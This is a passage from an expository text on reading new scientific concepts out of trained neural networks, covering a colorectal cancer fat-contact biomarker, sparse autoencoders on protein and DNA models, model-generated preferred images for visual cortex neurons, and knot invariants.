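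One network marked the tumour on each slide. A second network took small square patches from the marked areas and gave each patient a risk score. It trained on the slides and the patients' survival, without notes from pathologists about what to look for. Its AUC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 on 1,239 new patients and 0.69 on another 738 from later years. Nine standard facts about a patient, including the depth of the tumour and whether it had reached the lymph nodes, explained only 18% of the variation in the scores.

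To explain the rest, the researchers used a third network, which measures how alike two images are, to sort the patches into 200 groups of similar images. They then calculated how much of each patient's tumour fell into each group. These 200 numbers explained 73% of the variation in the risk scores in the first set of patients and 80% in the second. Ten of the groups alone explained about 60%, and three pathologists described what the patches in each of the ten had in common.

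One group of patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest group. The patches in the highest-scoring group showed small clusters of poorly organised tumour cells beside fat, which the researchers named the *tumour-adipose feature*, or TAF. The amount of TAF in a patient's tumour, used alone, had an AUC of 0.66 in the first set of patients and 0.68 in the second. That is 81% and 98% of the full model's above-chance performance, a far larger share than any retinal feature recovers. The share is high partly because the full model's AUC was only about 0.2 above chance.

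TAF might be an indirect measure of depth. The outer part of the bowel wall contains fat, so a tumour that has grown far enough will reach it, and doctors already know that deep tumours are more dangerous. Wulczyn and colleagues checked this by looking only at tumours in the same depth category, T3, and found that TAF still predicted survival.

Until then, a computer had measured TAF. To find out whether people could see it, the researchers showed 200 patches to two pathologists and three people who were not specialists in reading tissue slides. The pathologists identified TAF correctly in 87.0% and 90.5% of patches, and the others in 90.0% to 95.5%. As with the retina, expertise gave no apparent advantage. In a later study by L'Imperio and colleagues, pathologists learned to score TAF on whole slides, and their scores predicted survival. Their agreement on which tumours had widespread TAF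 was 0.69 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

### The same feature, found with a microscope

In the same year, pathologists in Augsburg described a very similar feature, found by looking at slides, which they called SARIFA ("Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas"). The tissue around a tumour usually responds by forming a barrier of scar-like fibres or immune cells. In SARIFA the barrier is missing at the tumour's advancing edge, and at least one tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells touches fat cells directly. Märkl, Reitsam and colleagues (2024), in *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, explain that they chose five because pathologists already count groups of up to four cells as another warning sign, tumour budding. Checking one slide took an average of 21.6 seconds.

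*Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024), written by members of both teams, compared the two features in patches that Wulczyn's team had published. SARIFA appeared in 117 of the 175 TAF patches (66.9%), including all 25 closest to the centre of the TAF group, and in none of the 125 patches without TAF. In the TAF patches without SARIFA, a thin layer of fibres or immune cells often separated the tumour from the fat. Sometimes only mucus from the tumour touched the fat, and sometimes what looked like tumour cells were immune cells or small nerve clusters.

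The researchers then used tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection, to test whether nearness to fat matters without contact. Of 138 tumours without SARIFA, 45 had TAF. Survival in these patients was not significantly worse than in the other 93, which Reitsam and colleagues take as a sign that direct contact drives most of the effect. But the sample is too small to show that nearness is harmless, and overall survival tended to be shorter in patients with TAF (p = 0.22). The team also recorded only whether TAF was present, while Wulczyn's AUCs were based on its amount.

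The genetic evidence points the same way but has a weakness. Genes for handling fat were more active in tumours with SARIFA than in tumours with TAF alone. These included FABP4 and CD36, which help cells take up and transport fatty acids. But the measurements came from ground-up tissue, and fat cells also use these genes heavily, so a sample with more fat would show the same pattern even if the tumour cells had not changed. Work on stomach cancer partly avoids this problem. Märkl and colleagues report that separate measurements of different parts of the tissue found FABP4 raised in the tumour cells too, and that staining showed fat droplets inside tumour cells near the fat but not in the tumour's centre. They suspect that the tumour cells feed on the fat and that a weak immune response lets them reach it. They found no link between SARIFA and the patient's weight.

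Evidence that SARIFA predicts survival is much stronger. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of bowel cancer that had adjusted for other risk factors such as stage. Across seven groups totalling 5,932 patients, those with SARIFA died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of those without it (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). For death from any cause, the ratio was 1.53 across 4,545 patients. The results were consistent from group to group, including two in Finland. All the studies used existing records, though, and there were too few to test whether disappointing results had gone unpublished. Two of the four authors belong to the Augsburg group that first described the feature. The analysis also compared tumours touching fat cells with all other tumours, so it can't show how much contact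 adds to the predictive value of being near fat.

Märkl and colleagues list two more survival models, by different teams, whose explanation images highlighted fat close to the tumour. One recent network instead relied mainly on the fibrous tissue around the tumour. Still, a feature that several networks and a group of pathologists found separately is unlikely to be an artifact of one hospital's slides.

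TAF and SARIFA are both recombinations, since each can be defined in one sentence of ordinary pathology terms. SARIFA, the human version, has the more exact definition, and if contact is what matters, it is also closer to the biology.

The survival network may still have given higher scores to the patches with contact, but Reitsam and colleagues did not test this. The TAF group came from the separate network that sorts images by general resemblance. Each patch was about half a millimetre wide and held hundreds of cells, so a patch with a thin barrier looks much like a patch without one. If the survival network did score them differently, the sorting step lost the detail, and the pathologists in Augsburg recovered it without knowing about the survival network.

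## What sparse autoencoders found in models of DNA and proteins

The tumour study lost detail when a separate network sorted the patches by overall similarity. A *sparse autoencoder* instead gets its groups from the model itself. It is a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders on several large models of DNA and proteins, whose inputs are long strings of letters that even experts can barely read.

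### How a sparse autoencoder works

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and ESM-2, a protein model from Meta, learned by predicting hidden amino acids. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) examined a small version with 320 neurons in each layer and found that at most 46 neurons per layer matched anything in the standard protein database. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network tracks more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over many neurons.

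Simon and Zou's autoencoder converts a layer's 320 numbers into 10,240 feature activations, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the 320 numbers from those:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of the layer's list of numbers x, b is a constant list, dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. Training reduces

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

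The first part of the training loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, with a weight λ that the researchers set, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each amino acid with few features. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) replaces this penalty with a hard limit, keeping the k most active features (64 in some experiments) and setting the rest to zero.

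Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and both have an activation of 2. An autoencoder can reconstruct this exactly with two features, one for each neuron, for a total activity of 4. It can also do so with a single feature pointing halfway between them, with an activity of 2.83, so the penalty on total activity favours the single feature. This lets an autoencoder find directions that no single neuron represents. It can also make the autoencoder wrongly merge two unrelated properties that often occur together, because one feature incurs a smaller penalty than two.

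Another known fault is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature fails to activate wherever a narrower one applies. A feature labeled "helix" might stay off in the helices that have a narrower feature. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their hard limit may make this worse.

A single concept can also be split across several features. For the alpha helix, a common coil shape in proteins, Adams and colleagues found separate features for the start of a helix, for helices buried inside the protein, and for other variations. When they allowed fewer active features at a time, or gave the autoencoder more features to choose from, they got more features that respond to just one family of related proteins. The number of features found in a model therefore depends partly on the researchers' choices.

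Autoencoders find features even in networks that have learned nothing. Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled network. Hundreds of the resulting features each responded to one particular amino acid, but none matched any of the more complex biological concepts they tested.

### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Pleiades is a 7-billion-parameter model of human DNA and its methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens. Dying cells shed short pieces of DNA into the blood, and Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments. The company used blood from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's.

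Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes an attempt to find out what the classifier was using. Probes showed that Pleiades' last layer encoded both the methylation and the length of a fragment. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and traced the classifier's output back to individual features. Nine features accounted for most of the classification, and all nine tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation, because earlier work on Alzheimer's had concentrated on it.

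To test the idea, they built a simple model that did not use Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training patients. They did the same with methylation and with estimates of which cell types the DNA came from, and tested everything on 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA.

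| What the simple model used | AUC on the 25 outside people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

With 25 people there are at most 156 ways to pair a patient with a healthy person, so the intervals are very wide. Fragment length probably does better than guessing. It is much less certain that it does better than methylation, since the two intervals mostly overlap.

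Pleiades' own score is harder to establish. The Decoding Bio newsletter *BioByte 146* gives an AUC of 0.82 from the original preprint, but no details of the patients behind it. With that figure, fragment length recovers (0.78 − 0.50) / (0.82 − 0.50), or about 88%, of the model's above-chance performance. Given the interval around 0.78 alone, this share could be anywhere from 19% to 141%. The trade magazine GEN reports an 89% "success rate" for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's together, and if that were an AUC, the share would be 72%. The recovered share is probably large, but it is too uncertain to quote to two digits.

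The seven measures came partly from earlier cancer research, so the simple model is not a direct readout of the nine features.

Goodfire warns that fragment length might track the disease or a confounder. For example, if a tube of blood stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA, so a study that handled patients' and controls' samples differently would create a difference in length. The team tried to limit such effects by replacing each person's raw values with ranks across regions, and OPTIMA's samples came from a different collection. The combined model also failed to detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which is some evidence that it isn't detecting a general difference between sick and healthy people's samples. These checks don't rule out a confounder shared by both Alzheimer's studies.

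If the result holds up, it combines known ideas in a new way. Biologists could already measure fragment length, and cancer researchers were using it for early detection, but linking it to Alzheimer's was new. Many of the 11 measures count fragments shorter than the stretch of DNA wound around one protein spool, a unit biologists already call a nucleosome.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and Prima Mente is a customer. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* is a customer story on its website that describes the biomarkers as still undergoing experimental validation. The company's *Life Sciences* page nonetheless calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, which is a strong claim for a result based on 25 people.

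### Matching features to the databases

The Pleiades team looked for the features behind one prediction. Other teams have catalogued every feature in a layer and checked how many match something biologists have already documented.

Simon and Zou took 433 concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs, from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that experts have reviewed. In ESM-2's best layer, 2,548 of the 10,240 features, about a quarter, matched a concept. Across layers, under 20% did. In any given layer, the matched features covered at most 143 of the 433 concepts, so many features shared a concept.

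The matching rule is generous. A feature counts as matching a concept if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. Precision is the share of the amino acids that the feature marks which belong to the concept. Recall is normally the share of the concept's amino acids that the feature marks, but many features mark only one or two key positions in a long region. One feature marks two positions in an enzyme region hundreds of amino acids long, and its ordinary recall is 1%. Simon and Zou therefore gave a feature full credit for each region where it marks at least one amino acid. This is sensible, but a feature that does so in every region can pass when only 34% of the amino acids it marks belong to the concept.

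The matches do seem to reflect real biology. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) examined how ESM-2 features with a database match responded when one amino acid in a protein changed. It found that the more positions at which the change silenced a matched feature, the worse the altered protein worked in laboratory tests, although the autoencoder had never been trained on such tests.

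For DNA, the largest example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute trained on 9 trillion DNA letters and described in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* reports training an autoencoder on one layer and scoring its features against known concepts. Some features matched the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, the local shapes of proteins, and prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. Because this scoring can only identify known concepts, the results are good evidence that Evo 2 learned standard biology but almost no evidence about whether it learned anything else.

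A later outside test showed that "prophage" only approximately describes what the prophage feature responds to. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, ran the feature on its own set of genomes. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or activated in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, nearly as high as the 0.680 of a classifier trained on Evo 2.

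### Following up the features that matched nothing

More than 80% of ESM-2's features had no Swiss-Prot label. A feature can go unmatched simply because the databases are incomplete, so the missing labels don't show that the model has thousands of concepts that biologists lack. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (2025) reports that a leading database of short functional motifs held only about 350 of them in 2025, because finding one takes slow laboratory work.

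Simon and Zou found several cases in which the gap was in the database's labels. One feature marks a single position in the Nudix box, a known motif. It was strongly active in one protein without the Nudix label, and another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein has the motif. They used a second feature in the same way to find a missing label for a well-known family of protein-cutting enzymes. A third suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind their sugar and magnesium, which still needs checking. They also recognised that a cluster of unlabelled features responds to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars. Another unlabelled feature picked out the hexapeptide beta helix, a rare spiral shape that already had a name.

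They also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, describe 1,200 features, using examples of proteins that activated each feature to different degrees. Claude then used each description to predict how strongly new proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and measured activation was 0.72, which corresponds to about half of the variation in activation. The correlation depended little on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot. The test only checks predictions of which proteins activate a feature, so a description that gives the right protein family can score well without identifying what in the protein activates the feature.

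By 2026 this approach had produced complete catalogues. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on a protein model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-5 agents wrote a description of every feature. The largest groups were structural motifs (3,096) and binding sites for small molecules (2,984), and only 271 features fell outside the eleven main categories. Going from under 20% of features with a label to 100% with a description does not by itself show better understanding, because a language model told to describe a feature will write a description whether or not a good one exists. It will also use existing vocabulary, so such a catalogue has no place for a new concept.

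Some unmatched features may also reflect the model more than the proteins. Adams and colleagues found that many respond to a single protein family. One is strongly active at the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down antibiotics, but barely active at similar helices elsewhere. A biologist would want to know what the helix does, but the feature may only reflect the resemblance among these proteins. Simon and Zou cite evidence that such models mostly store patterns that evolution has preserved, not the chemistry behind them. Similarly, the network trained on planetary orbits predicted well from a patchwork of local rules.

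Features that predict a laboratory measurement are better candidates for something new. Adams and colleagues trained simple models on their features to predict properties such as how much heat a protein withstands and where in the cell it ends up. Many of the most useful features matched causes biologists already knew. They suggest that predictive features with no known function may be involved in unknown mechanisms, and they offer a viewer for others to investigate them.

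*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) goes a little further with nanobodies, small antibody fragments valued for their stability. Features associated with a high melting point marked chemical bonds and positions already known to stabilise these proteins, as well as amino acids that nobody had studied in this role. Specialists had to interpret each feature by hand, and the new amino acids are still candidates. If experiments confirm them, each will be a known building block at a known position with a newly discovered effect, which is again a recombination.

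## Models of visual cortex that generate the images neurons prefer

Biologists have yet to test most of the unlabelled protein features in the laboratory. Neuroscientists who model the brain's visual areas can test a model's feature within days, because their models predict how strongly a particular neuron responds to a particular image, which they can measure again. They use the model to compute the image that should excite the neuron most, show it to the animal, and record the neuron's response.

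### Oriented edges and Gabor patches

Signals from the eye enter the cortex at the primary visual cortex (V1), then pass through further areas, including V4 in the middle of the chain and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) near its end. The physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in V1 that respond to edges at a particular angle in a small part of the visual field. Some of these neurons, called *simple cells*, need the edge in an exact position, while others, called *complex cells*, tolerate small shifts. Neuroscientists call the image that makes a neuron fire most its preferred image.

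The textbook preferred image for a V1 neuron is a *Gabor patch*, a few parallel stripes that fade towards the edges. If the stripes are vertical, the brightness at a point (x, y) is exp(−(x² + y²)/2s²) · cos(2πfx + φ), where s sets the patch's size, f how narrow the stripes are, and φ where the light and dark stripes fall. But according to *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, many V1 neurons are neither simple nor complex cells, and classical models often fail to predict their responses to natural scenes. Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, recorded from 128 sites in two monkeys. In V1/V2, V4 and IT, the best photograph typically produced a stronger response than the best Gabor patch or line figure.

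### Computing a preferred image

Experimenters cannot find a neuron's preferred image by trying every image. Even if each pixel is only black or white, there are 2^10,000 (about 10^3,010) possible images of 100 by 100 pixels, and an experimenter can show an animal only a few thousand in a session. Walker and Sinz, with colleagues in Houston and Tübingen, published a way around this problem in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most* (2019).

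On the first day, the researchers showed an awake mouse 5,000 photographs for half a second each. A microscope recorded the activity of more than 2,000 V1 neurons, which fluoresced when active. Overnight, the researchers trained a network to predict every neuron's response to every photograph. All the neurons shared the network's first three layers, and each neuron then had its own weighted sum of their output. The network also accounted for the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running, which affect the responses. Neurons vary in their response to the same image, so no model can predict them perfectly. This one reached 77.8% of the accuracy that the neurons' variability allowed.

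The researchers then used the network to create images. They kept its weights fixed and changed the picture instead, a method called *gradient ascent*. They started from a random picture and calculated how the predicted response would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. They shifted every pixel a little in the direction that raised the prediction, and repeated the step until it stopped rising:

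new image = old image + step size × ∂(predicted response)/∂(image)

Different random starts led to nearly the same final image.

Altering an image pixel by pixel did not work for mug shots, and it could mislead here too, since the network might predict a strong response to a pattern that has no effect on the real cell. But over the following days Walker and Sinz showed the images to the same neurons, which they found again with a three-dimensional scan of the tissue, so a failed prediction would have been obvious at once. Few other opaque predictors allow this check. Researchers who morph an X-ray until a network classifies it as COVID-19 can't find out whether the real chance of disease went up, because the altered X-ray belongs to no patient.

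### Corners and checkerboards in the mouse

Walker and Sinz made preferred images for 750 neurons, 150 in each of five mice. Many of the images looked nothing like Gabor patches. They had sharp corners, checkerboards, irregular dotted textures and curved strokes. The researchers compared them with several alternatives, after giving all the images the same average brightness and contrast:

| Alternative image | Neurons tested | Responded more to the network's image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
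|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template from a simpler, linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to the same area | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The Gabor comparison is the most direct evidence against the textbook description, but it comes from a single mouse. The network also chose the Gabor patches, so it may have misjudged and missed a better one. The 750 neurons were among the easiest to model, because the researchers picked cells that responded reliably and that both the network and the linear model predicted reasonably well. Within that group, the result is hard to dismiss. The textbook model implies that a neuron's linear template and its preferred image are the same picture, and for most of these neurons they weren't.

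The features also occur in ordinary photographs. The team searched 5,000 new photographs for the crops that the network predicted would excite each neuron most, and these crops closely resembled the computed images. But on average, only 1.6% of the photographs had a predicted response more than half as strong as the computed image's.

### Driving neurons in the monkey

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a similar method to control neurons in monkeys' V4. They took a network trained to recognise objects in more than a million labelled images and matched its units to V4 neurons, 5 to 40 at a time. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the computed images raised the target neurons' activity about 40% above the level that natural images produced. The researchers also tried to excite one neuron while keeping its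 neighbours quiet. For most neurons, the researchers did this with little increase in the others' activity, though they describe the method as "not yet perfect".

DiCarlo presented the work as an answer to people who doubt that such models provide understanding, saying, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful". The model let researchers control neurons without translating its concepts into human terms, much as Hewitt and colleagues could shorten a chatbot's answers with the word "lack" without knowing why it worked.

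The models were also much less accurate on the computed images than on ordinary ones, at 54% against nearly 90%. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, examined this gap in V4 recordings from three monkeys. On natural images, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was above 0.6 for 85% of the recording sites. On synthetic images, it was above 0.6 for only 38% and below 0.4 for another 40%. Refitting the models to the synthetic images improved their predictions for those images but made them almost useless on natural ones. An image that excites a neuron as predicted therefore confirms the model for that image, but is much weaker evidence that the model has captured how the neuron responds to other images.

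Researchers can avoid the model's errors by using the neuron's firing to guide the search. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, did this in the IT cortex of six monkeys. They used an image generator, trained on more than a million photographs, that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Each experiment started with 40 random textures. The researchers showed these to the monkey, kept the ten lists whose pictures produced the most firing, made 30 new lists by mixing and mutating the old ones, and showed the monkey the new set. They repeated this for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours.

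The neurons' response to the evolving pictures rose in 45 of 46 experiments. Each site's strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved images drew the stronger response in 24 of these. One neuron produced much the same picture on three different days, a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, the same neuron responded most to monkeys' faces and torsos. Another site evolved something resembling a person in the mask and gown that a member of the animal-care staff wore on visits. Other sites evolved patterns that fit no clear category.

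Research groups have since tried the approach on people. For *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, researchers picked the 40 photographs, out of 72,000, that were predicted to activate a whole brain region most, and also generated new images. The measured activity matched the target well, but a region contains many neurons, so we can learn little about any one feature from its preferred image.

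### One neuron, a centipede, a truck and a bridge

An evolved picture depends on what the generator can draw. If the generator tends to draw animals, the winning picture will probably look like an animal. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, therefore ran two searches at once from the same recording site, each with its own generator. One generator, DeePSim, mostly draws textures without whole objects. The other, BigGAN, draws realistic objects. In each area they counted the searches that raised the firing rate significantly:

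| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

Realistic objects worked better at later stages of the visual pathway. In posterior IT, the two generators did about equally well, and they often produced very different pictures that excited the same site to the same degree. For one site, the first generator produced a brown curved surface and the second produced a bird on grass whose neck had a similar curve.

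Wang and Ponce conclude that these neurons respond to small local motifs that appear in many kinds of object. That would explain why a single neuron can respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, which no ordinary word groups together. Their measurements support the conclusion only weakly. They mapped which parts of each picture were associated with the neuron's activity, and the maps for two pictures from the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for pictures from different sites. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but a correlation of 0.13 is low enough that some sites may respond to several unrelated things, which Wang and Ponce accept may happen during part of the response. They also found that posterior IT neurons favoured textures at first and object-like features later, so the features a neuron appears to prefer depend on when researchers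 measure its response.

### What a single picture leaves out

A preferred image doesn't show which of its details matter. If the image is a corner on a checked background, the neuron may need both or only the corner. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran et al., 2026) addressed this by computing 20 images for each neuron instead of one. The images had to differ from each other as much as possible, pixel by pixel, and the network had to predict that each would produce at least 85% of the response to the neuron's single best image. The neuron needs the features that stay the same across the set.

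They first tested the method on simulated cells whose rules they knew. For simple cells, all 20 images were nearly the same Gabor patch. For complex cells, the stripes had the same angle and width but shifted from image to image, as expected. Among real neurons in mouse V1, they found a few of each kind and many of a kind that nobody had described. In these, one part of the neuron's patch of the visual field responds to a fixed pattern, and the other responds to almost any crop of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call this *bipartite invariance*. The texture part responds best to finer detail than the fixed part does, so they suggest that these neurons help detect object boundaries, where texture often changes abruptly.

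They then showed the images to the living neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat below the predicted 85%. Because mice have poor eyesight, the team also tested whether a neuron's 20 images looked different to a mouse. They trained a classifier to distinguish two of the images using the activity of the surrounding V1 neurons, and it was typically right 80% of the time.

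A neuron's preferred image also doesn't show what makes the neuron fire less. Many neurons fire at a steady rate even when the animal is looking at a blank grey screen, so their activity can drop as well as rise. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) modelled 453 neurons from V1 and 394 from V4 in macaque monkeys. For each neuron, they used gradient ascent to find the image with the highest predicted response and gradient descent to find the one with the lowest. They also used the models to score 1.2 million photographs.

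Many neurons responded to two quite different features, one that raised their activity and one that lowered it. Photographs that resembled a mixture of the two produced responses in between. An earlier version of *Dual-feature selectivity* tested whether the lowest-scoring photographs were a random assortment. It used a program tuned to human judgements of similarity to measure how alike the bottom ten were, and found that they shared visible features, as the highest-scoring ones did. The findings depend heavily on the models' predictions, which were accurate enough to use for 98% of the V1 neurons but only 52% of those in V4. If the findings are right, a catalogue of preferred images would describe only half of what many neurons respond to.

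### A picture as a translation

Rose and colleagues call their evolved images "pictorial descriptions" of the colours, shapes and textures that a site encodes. These pictures get around the limit that Ludwig and Mullainathan ran into, since they can show a feature that nobody has a word for. But a viewer still has to work out what a picture is an example of, and will usually do so with familiar words.

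Words that describe the images a neuron prefers can be badly wrong about what the neuron responds to. Rose and colleagues ran the photographs that their recording sites responded to through Google's image-labelling program. The labels for IT were sensible, such as "face", "snout" and "macaque". The labels for V1 and V2 included "national park" in one monkey and "alarm clock" in the other. Neurons in V1 and V2 presumably responded to lines and contours in the photographs, but the program tends to name the scene instead.

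Accurate labels lose detail too. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*, Cowley, a neuroscientist there, describes some V4 cells as neurons that "love dots". But the model of one such cell responded most to three or four small dots towards the right of the image, and much less to a large dot. Anyone who had only the word "dots" would predict many of its responses wrongly.

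Showing people a picture is therefore closer to teaching by example than to giving them a definition. It counts as a translation only if they can then recognise the feature in new images. Ponce and colleagues found that a neuron responds more strongly to new images the more they resemble its evolved picture, but they measured resemblance with a network rather than by human judgement. Researchers could test people by showing them a neuron's pictures and asking which of two new photographs excites it more, much as Delavari's participants compared retinas. Without such a test, a patterned image that fits no category could show a new concept that people could learn, or a jumble of parts that happen to excite one cell.

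Most of the features that these teams describe in words are combinations of familiar concepts. Corners, checkerboards and dots are familiar, and the teams discovered that particular neurons respond to them. Bipartite invariance is a new name, but its definition is one sentence in terms that neuroscientists already used. Ding and colleagues could write that definition because they had 20 pictures to compare for each neuron.

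### Shrinking the model until people can read it

Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, tried to make the model itself easier to understand. They started with a network of 60 million parameters that predicts how V4 neurons in macaques respond to images, and reduced it to small networks that each model one neuron with about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer than the original.

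The 2023 preprint *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* describes recordings from three monkeys in 44 sessions, with about 78,000 different images. The researchers chose some of the images by finding those for which the predictions of copies of the current model differed most, so that each session would fill gaps in the earlier data. The resulting model accounted for about 60% of the variation in the responses, after a correction for the neurons' own variability, compared with 45% for a standard object-recognition network.

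A small network trained directly on the recordings accounted for only 11% of the variation because there were too few images. The researchers instead had the large model predict responses to 12 million photographs and trained a small network to reproduce its predictions, a technique called *distillation*. They then *pruned* the small network, removing the filters that contributed least until performance had dropped by 5%. (A filter is a small grid of weights that a layer slides across the image to look for one local pattern.) The typical compact model had 164 filters, against about 150,000 in the large one, and accounted for 55% of the variation, roughly nine-tenths of what the large model achieved. At least for this narrow task, the large model's accuracy did not depend on its size, though this does not settle whether models become harder to interpret as they grow stronger.

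The team tested the compact models on living neurons. For 78 neurons in two monkeys, computed images produced about 2.5 times the average response to random photographs. The best photographs from a set of 500,000 produced about 2.4 times the average, although the models had predicted that the computed images would be clearly better. The researchers also made adversarial images by changing each pixel by an average of only 4% of its range, which was hard to see. Images meant to raise a neuron's response raised it by 84% on average, and those meant to lower it lowered it by 33%. Buckner had raised the possibility that such images are mere artefacts of how a network processes pictures, but these were not, because the monkeys' neurons reacted to the same tiny changes.

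A model with 164 filters fits on one page. The researchers picked one whose preferred images were full of dots and switched off its filters one at a time. None of the filters in the first three layers was a dot detector. Switching off one filter in the fourth layer destroyed the model's preference for small dots over large ones, so the preference had to arise where that filter combines the results of the third layer. The third layer had 54 filters, and 40 of them could go with little effect on this preference. The team examined the six that mattered most:

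- Four filters respond to curved corners, one for each corner of a dot (top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right), and add to the response.
- Two filters respond to long, straight edges and subtract from it.

When the dot is small, the four corner signals overlap and add up to a strong response, and there are no long edges to reduce it. When the dot is large, its corners are too far apart for their signals to overlap, and its long edges reduce the response further. A tiny dot produces too little corner signal to cause much response.

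Unlike a picture, this explanation shows why the response falls when the dot grows, and it predicts the response to dots that nobody has yet shown. It also predicts how the brain might be wired, in that a V4 dot neuron should receive excitatory input from neurons that respond to corners and inhibitory input from neurons that respond to large edges. Cowley and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for others to test by tracing connections or switching off particular neurons. Like the dots, the mechanism recombines existing ideas, since corners, edges and inhibition were all standard in the study of vision.

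The tests on living neurons support the compact model's predictions, but they don't show that the brain computes its responses in the same way, because the compact model imitates a larger model that itself imitates the neuron. The compact model also leaves out known features of the cortex, such as connections that loop back. Cowley and colleagues say that adding these would be straightforward and might make the models even smaller.

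The team modelled more than 200 neurons and chose the dot neuron because its preference was easy to see. Compression worked in V1 and IT as well as V4, so small models are probably available for many neurons. It is unknown how many of those models contain a mechanism that can be described in a paragraph.

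## New quantities in mathematics and physics

Cowley's team could explain how their model detects dots but couldn't prove that a living neuron does it the same way. Mathematicians can write a proposed feature as a formula and then prove or refute claims about it. Their data are also exact. A table of knots doesn't come from hospital scanners, so it can't contain the artifacts that misled the X-ray researchers. If reading a trained model can produce a new concept, mathematics is a good place to look for one.

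### The natural slope of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart with *invariants*, quantities that stay the same however someone deforms the loop without cutting it. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. The space around most knots also has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic. The knot completely determines this geometry, so the geometry's volume and lengths are invariants too. Before 2021, nobody had linked the signature to this geometry.

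Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a network to predict a knot's signature from a list of geometric measurements. On new knots it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for a baseline, and it was never off by more than 2. They then calculated which inputs the network was most sensitive to, as a saliency map does for pixels, except that these inputs were named measurements. Three measurements stood out, and a second network trained on only those three did as well as the first.

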